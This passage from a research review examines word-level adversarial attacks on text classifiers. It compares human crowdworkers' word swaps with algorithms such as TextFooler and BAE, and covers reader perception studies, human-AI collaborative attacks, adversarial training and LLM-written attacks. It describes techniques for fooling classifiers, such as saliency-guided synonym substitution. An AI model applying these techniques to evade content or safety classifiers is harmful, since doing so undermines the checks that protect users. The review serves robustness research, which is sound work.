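- Between a word's saliency and how late a worker replaced it: −0.05. Workers replaced salient words very slightly earlier.
- Between the average saliency of the replaced words and whether the attack succeeded: 0.26.
- Between the saliency of the words replaced in one step and the fall in confidence at that step: 0.12.

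They drew opposite conclusions from these numbers. After reporting the first correlation, they wrote that it gave no additional support for using saliency in automated attacks. A few paragraphs later, they wrote that their results did give additional support, because people also tend to use saliency.

The correlations don't conflict, because they measure different things. The first concerns which words people chose, and it explains only 0.25% of the variation in order. The other two concern which changes worked. Changing salient words can help even if nobody picks them on purpose. Some link between salience and success is almost automatic, because every swap removes the original word, much as masking does. Mozes and colleagues pointed out that the link isn't guaranteed, since the substitute may raise the classifier's confidence again. Showing that people preferred salient words would have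 required comparing the words they replaced with the words they left alone.

### Do these habits explain the low query count?

If a habit made people efficient, it should be more common in their successful attacks than in their failed ones, but most of these habits weren't. The frequency gap was 0.5 in people's successes and 0.6 in their failures, and across all attackers neither the gap nor the share of sentiment words differed significantly between successful and failed attacks. People's successful swaps were less close in meaning than their failed ones, the reverse of the expected pattern. Only saliency was associated with success, and TextFooler and BAE already use it. The interface also showed workers the saliencies, so it is unclear from the data whether people would find these words unaided.

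The closest thing to an experiment came two years earlier, when Mozes and colleagues ran preliminary tests in which attack algorithms could use only substitutes as frequent as the original words. The attacks became substantially less successful because they had fewer candidates. Copying people's preference for common words may therefore make an algorithm's texts harder to detect, but there is no sign that it would reduce the number of queries the algorithm needs.

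A simpler explanation is that people reject bad candidates in their heads. TextFooler may try dozens of synonyms for one word on the classifier, while a person thinks of several and submits one. The data contain only the swaps that workers submitted, so the 2022 analysis could not test this explanation.

The statistics also make the results look more certain than they are. The tests on word pairs treat each pair as independent, but the 1,303 human pairs come from 43 people at most, or about 30 pairs each. If one person's choices correlate with each other at 0.05, the effective sample is 1,303 / (1 + 29 × 0.05) ≈ 530 pairs. The difference in frequency between people and algorithms is large enough to remain significant at that sample size, but the −0.05 correlation for saliency may not be. The frequency test also seems to cover about 12,000 pairs, compared with 8,114 in the tests on sentiment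 words, and Mozes and colleagues don't explain why.

They did acknowledge several other limits. The analysis covers only informal film reviews, from the only existing data set of human word-level attacks. They did not look at other patterns, such as which parts of speech people changed, and 170 texts are probably too few for machine learning to find patterns of its own. They also had no information about the workers' language proficiency, general cognitive abilities or experience with similar tasks, so they could not tell whether some people are better at these attacks than others because of such traits.

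## What later studies found about altered texts and human attackers

Later studies tested more attacks on more kinds of text with human readers. Two of them found the algorithms' output much worse than the 2021 raters had, partly because of how the researchers selected the texts. Others examined what human attackers can do with an algorithm's help, or when free to write whatever they like.

### Where the 90% figure comes from

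In 2021, Wang, Xu and colleagues, in *Adversarial GLUE*, applied 14 attack methods to five tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of tests for language models. They wanted a benchmark of valid examples, so they filtered the results. They concluded that around 90% of the automated examples changed the meaning or misled human annotators. But the 90% covers the whole filtering process, and people did only the second half of it:

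1. Each attack targeted one of three models, and an example stayed only if it fooled the other two as well.
2. Word-level examples had to leave at least 85% of the words unchanged. Together, these two automatic filters removed 60% to 80% of the examples.
3. Five crowdworkers labelled each remaining text, and at least four had to agree. This removed another 30% to 40% of what was left.
4. The majority's label had to match the original one, which removed a further 20% to 30%.

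Readers therefore rejected roughly 50% to 70% of the texts they saw. The first filter has little to do with validity, since a text that fools BERT but not RoBERTa can still be readable. Only the last step resembles the 2021 measure, by which 7% to 18% of the algorithms' successful texts had changed sentiment. The 20% to 30% is still worse, but by much less than the 90%.

The third step does point to a problem that average ratings can hide. Many of the texts TextFooler produced from single-sentence film reviews had no clear sentiment. Before filtering, annotators' agreement about TextFooler's versions of these reviews was only 0.20, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

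### People and algorithms working together

You and Lowd (2022), in *Towards Stronger Adversarial Baselines Through Human-AI Collaboration*, argued that people have good intuitions about language but poor ones about neural networks, while algorithms are often the opposite. They built an interface with four modes:

- **Auto:** an algorithm makes the attack, and the person only rates it.
- **Manual:** the person alters the text and sees only the classifier's prediction.
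- **Select:** the algorithm picks up to five words and suggests substitutes. The person chooses among them or types another.
- **Saliency:** the person alters the text with the help of a saliency map that updates after each change.

One of their examples is a film review that mentions "all the Pabst Blue Ribbon beer they can drink" and calls the trip "the ultimate road-trip". The algorithm by Ren and colleagues replaced "Blue" with "disconsolate". A person working from the same idea wrote "Pabst cheap beer", which also made the classifier predict negative, with 83% confidence. The person's version reads much better, but it drops "Ribbon", which the 2021 rules would not have allowed.

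You and Lowd tested the system themselves, producing 532 examples from single-sentence film reviews. Select and Saliency had success rates comparable to the algorithms', while Manual had a lower one. The human-written texts scored higher for grammar and plausibility, and people used fewer queries but put in more effort.

The 2021 experiment left open whether the saliency colours helped. The difference between Manual and Saliency in the pilot suggests that the colours do help, at least for people who know what saliency means. But this is weak evidence, because You and Lowd knew what they hoped to find and rated their own texts. When they published the pilot, they were still waiting for ethics approval for a full study with about 54 native speakers and independent raters.

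### A larger test with readers

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) carried out the most thorough check on the algorithms in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, surveying 378 people about nine word-level attacks. The texts were film reviews from IMDb and Rotten Tomatoes and business reviews from Yelp, and the classifiers were versions of DistilBERT, a smaller model based on BERT. Each participant first saw five altered and five unaltered texts, one at a time in random order. For each text, they chose a sentiment and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it.

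Readers gave the correct label to 71.9% of the altered texts and 88.8% of the originals. They suspected 60.3% of the altered texts and 21.4% of the originals of being altered by a computer. The table compares the four attacks that also appeared in the 2021 experiment. Both studies used the faster variant of Genetic.

| Attack | Correct label, 2023 | Sentiment preserved, 2021 | Suspected of alteration, 2023 | Loss of naturalness, 2021 |
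|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic | 84.2% | 86% | 46.5% | −0.16 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 93% | 61.5% | 0.67 |
| SememePSO | 63.5% | 82% | 68.5% | 0.17 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 82% | 50.6% | 0.20 |

Readers' accuracy in choosing the correct label did not differ significantly between the original texts and those altered by Genetic or TextFooler. Their accuracy was little better than chance for texts altered by BAE, and for those altered by SememePSO it was almost 19 points lower than in 2021.

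Text length is a plausible cause. Dyrmishi and colleagues used texts of at most 50 words, far shorter than the average IMDb review, so there were fewer other words to outweigh a reversed one like "neatest" in the review of the dull movie. In an example from You and Lowd, BAE changed "a bad sign" to "a good sign" at the end of a one-sentence review, removing its clearest criticism. BAE is prone to such reversals. TextFooler uses near-synonyms, so it should be less affected by short texts, and it was. But this explanation is untested, because no one has shown the same readers long and short texts altered by the same attacks.

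The studies also collected judgements differently. In 2021, Mozes and colleagues averaged several ratings per text and left out ties. In 2023, readers had to choose positive or negative, and almost every text had only one reader. A single reader makes mistakes that an average would cancel out, although the 88.8% for unaltered texts suggests that this accounts for only about 11 points.

### Why SememePSO looked so suspicious

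SememePSO's texts lost little naturalness in 2021, but in 2023 readers suspected them more than any other attack's. The selection of texts probably explains part of the difference. In 2021, SememePSO changed only 5.4% of the words in its successful texts. In 2023, Dyrmishi and colleagues chose texts so that light and heavy alterations, up to 40% of the words, appeared about equally often, which implies an average of roughly 20% for most attacks.

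Dyrmishi and colleagues found that readers became more suspicious as the number of changed words rose, but the number didn't affect whether they chose the correct label. So the heavy alterations may explain the suspicion, but they probably don't explain the lower scores for sentiment. They also affect the ranking of the attacks by suspicion, since Genetic, the least suspected, could change at most 20% of the words.

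The 2023 figures imply that readers would classify (61.5 + 78.6) / 2 ≈ 70% of texts correctly if half were originals and half were altered by TextFooler. This is close to the 69.2% that Morris and colleagues reported in 2020. When readers knew how many words had been altered, they found 52.4% of those words, while random picks would have found about a fifth.

### Readers and the grammar checker

Dyrmishi and colleagues also asked readers to compare altered texts with the originals. Readers said 40.6% of the altered texts had new grammar errors, but LanguageTool, the checker Mozes and colleagues had used, found errors of any kind in only 17.7%.

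This weakens the 2021 grammar results, which looked clearer than the naturalness ratings. In 2021, LanguageTool found added errors in 92.4% of BAE's texts and 22.4% of SememePSO's. Readers in 2023 saw added errors in 29.0% of BAE's and 39.1% of SememePSO's, which reverses the order. The two studies used different texts, and a long review gives an attack more chances to add an error. But a grammar checker may also readily flag a word fragment like "liest" and miss a real word that makes no sense in its place. The finding that people added errors to about a third of their texts therefore depends on a tool that readers often disagree with.

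The 2023 paper also concludes that grammar errors don't make readers suspicious, but this may come from reading a table backwards. The questionnaire asked whether the text followed grammar rules, so "no" meant that it had errors. Readers suspected 73.0% of the texts when they answered "no" and 44.6% when they answered "yes", so on this reading grammar errors do raise suspicion.

Another pair of results supports this reading. The paper reports that the attack CLARE produced the most texts with errors but the fewest with added errors, and that BERT-Attack produced the reverse. Across all nine attacks, the correlation between the two measures is about −0.91. That would be very odd if both counted errors, but it makes sense if the first counted texts that readers found grammatical. The 40.6% comes from a separate question, so this problem doesn't affect it.

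### Can word swaps prepare a model for human attackers?

Dyrmishi and colleagues did not test human attacks. In *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it* (2023), Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues asked whether training a model on automated attacks makes it harder for people to fool. Developers often add adversarial examples to the training data for this purpose.

Their main test used Adversarial NLI, a data set in which crowdworkers tried to fool models over three rounds. Each example has a premise and a hypothesis, and the model must decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. The workers wrote their own hypotheses, so they had much more freedom than the workers in the 2021 study. The second and third rounds targeted stronger models than the first.

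Sinha and colleagues started with a BERT model trained on the 16,900 human attacks from the first round. They added synthetic attacks based on that round and measured accuracy on all three rounds. Two of their methods for generating synthetic attacks imitated people. In direct imitation, a language model called T5 learned to write a hypothesis from a premise and the intended label. In steered imitation, a small classifier also nudged T5 towards the intended label as it wrote each word. BERT-Attack, like BAE, uses BERT to propose substitute words.

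| Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human attacks from round 1 | 44.1% | 32.5% | 29.4% |
| The same, plus TextFooler | 24.1% | 27.9% | 30.3% |
| The same, plus BERT-Attack | 35.1% | 29.0% | 31.3% |
| The same, plus direct imitation | 48.2% | 39.1% | 40.2% |
| The same, plus steered imitation | 50.1% | 43.4% | 39.9% |

Guessing among the three possible labels would score about 33%. Training on word swaps left the model's accuracy below that in the later rounds and made it much worse in the first round. Training on examples that imitated human attackers raised accuracy by 7 to 11 percentage points in the later rounds, although the model still got more than half the examples wrong.

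Incorrect labels may partly explain why TextFooler's examples were less useful for training. When Sinha and colleagues checked 100 examples from each method, only 51% of TextFooler's had the correct label, compared with 78% for steered imitation. But only 39% of the direct imitation examples were correctly labelled, and training on them still helped, so incorrect labels can't be the whole explanation. TextFooler's correctly labelled examples fooled the model 98% of the time, more than any other method's, so a high attack success rate did not predict whether an attack was useful for training.

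The results for hate speech were weaker. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, steered imitation raised the score on later rounds from 0.78 to 0.80 and from 0.77 to 0.79, and these gains were about the size of the standard errors. Sinha and colleagues didn't ask people to attack the improved models, so they could not tell whether attackers would adapt.

Training a model to imitate human attacks took a fairly large number of them. When T5 learned from about 1,000, the classifier's accuracy rose to 36.5% in the second round and 36.1% in the third. With 100 or 200, accuracy stayed below 30% in both rounds. These figures overstate what those numbers of attacks would achieve alone, because the classifier itself had already trained on the full first round. The 2021 data set has 170 altered reviews, of which about 83 fooled the classifier, so it is probably too small to train a model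 to imitate human attacks.

### Degrees of suspicion

In *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (2025), Tonni, Faustini and Dras asked crowdworkers to rate short film reviews from 1 (certainly unaltered) to 5 (certainly altered by a computer). Unlike a yes-or-no question, this scale can separate a text that seems slightly off from one that is obviously broken. Unaltered reviews averaged 2.05. Reviews altered by the Genetic attack averaged 2.23 and those altered by TextFooler 2.24, neither significantly different from the originals. Reviews altered by an attack that introduces typing errors averaged 2.55, and those altered by BAE averaged 2.68.

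These readers were less suspicious than those of 2023. They gave scores of 4 or 5 to 27% of the altered texts and 17% of the originals, a gap of 10 points, compared with 39 points in the earlier survey. Tonni and colleagues noted that counting every score above 1 as suspicion raises the figure for altered texts to 71%, closer to the earlier 60.3%. But it also raises the figure for originals to 61%, so the gap stays at 10 points. Both studies used short texts, so length can't account for the difference. The heavy alterations that Dyrmishi and colleagues deliberately included are a more likely explanation.

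Readers in 2023 suspected texts altered by TextFooler more than those altered by BAE, but in 2025 the order was reversed. Tonni and colleagues didn't know why. Readers also often disagreed with one another. Of the 315 texts that three people rated, only 43 got the same rating from all three.

Standard measures of how much a text resembles its original had almost no correlation with how suspicious readers found it (between −0.14 and 0.02). An attack can therefore pass a similarity filter and still look suspicious. Tonni and colleagues trained a model to predict suspicion, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.52 with human ratings. They then made TextFooler reject texts that the model scored as too suspicious. In 23 pairs of texts, readers preferred the new version 18 times. The comparison covered only texts where TextFooler had done badly and the new rule could improve the result.

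In *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness* (2025), the same team looked for the kinds of swap that readers dislike most. They showed people 1,800 pairs of original and altered customer reviews, with the changed words highlighted, and asked how close the two versions were. All the alterations came from TextFooler. The team examined three kinds:

- changed names, as when "the us and china" became "the us and porcelain"
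- words in the wrong form, such as "technician" for "technical"
- foreign words, such as the French "lois" for "bill"

Of the three kinds of swap, only changed names were significantly linked to worse ratings, and together the three explained just 0.4% of the variation. Only 22 texts had foreign words, too few to rule out an effect. Tonni and colleagues then blocked all three kinds of swap and made new versions of the 449 worst-rated texts. Readers rated 247 of the new versions closer to the original than the earlier ones.

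Some of that improvement would have happened anyway, because most of the texts had been selected for one person's bad rating, and a second person would often have rated the same text better. The team didn't collect new ratings for the unchanged versions, so the size of this effect is unknown. They also reported that the average for the whole set improved from 2.82 to 2.54, but they calculated it by keeping whichever version of each text had the better rating, so it could hardly have got worse.

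### Language models as attackers and targets

In 2021, Mozes and colleagues suggested that limiting changes to single-word swaps might be unrealistic even for people, and that future studies could let them rephrase. Language models have since made rephrasing easy. In *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025) had GPT-4-turbo rewrite 262 made-up personal stories to make them seem true.

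Rewriting aimed at human readers reduced their judgements to chance, and rewriting aimed at a classifier reduced its accuracy to 51%. Texts rewritten for one were less effective against the other, with classifiers still getting 63% to 78% right and people still doing better than chance. So what fools a person is partly different from what fools a classifier. However, these texts were completely rewritten to hide a lie, so they are not word-level adversarial examples.

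Language models can also write adversarial examples, as the crowdworkers did. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) includes a method that tells a model to replace words with synonyms while keeping the meaning, then checks whether the same model misclassifies the result. It repeats this up to twenty times, close to the number of queries people made in 2021. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) describes two automated attacks in which language models write natural-looking texts that fool GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, as well as models that the attacks never queried. Neither paper compares its texts with human-written ones.

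There is little evidence on how stronger models handle ordinary word swaps. *LBA* (2026) used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to judge short film reviews that five attacks had altered to fool BERT. GPT-4o labelled 91.5% of the originals correctly, but it appears to have given the original label to only 61% to 66% of the altered versions. Either the swaps fooled GPT-4o too, or they changed the sentiment and its new labels were right. The second explanation must be true in some cases, because human readers in 2023 gave the original label to only 71.9% of altered texts.

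Many researchers still test new attacks on old models. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) presents an attack that lowered BERT's accuracy on news articles from 95.1% to 73.2%, compared with 81.6% for BAE. Its other targets are even older types of network. Nobody seems to have published a replication of the 2021 experiment or tested a recent model on its 170 human-altered reviews.
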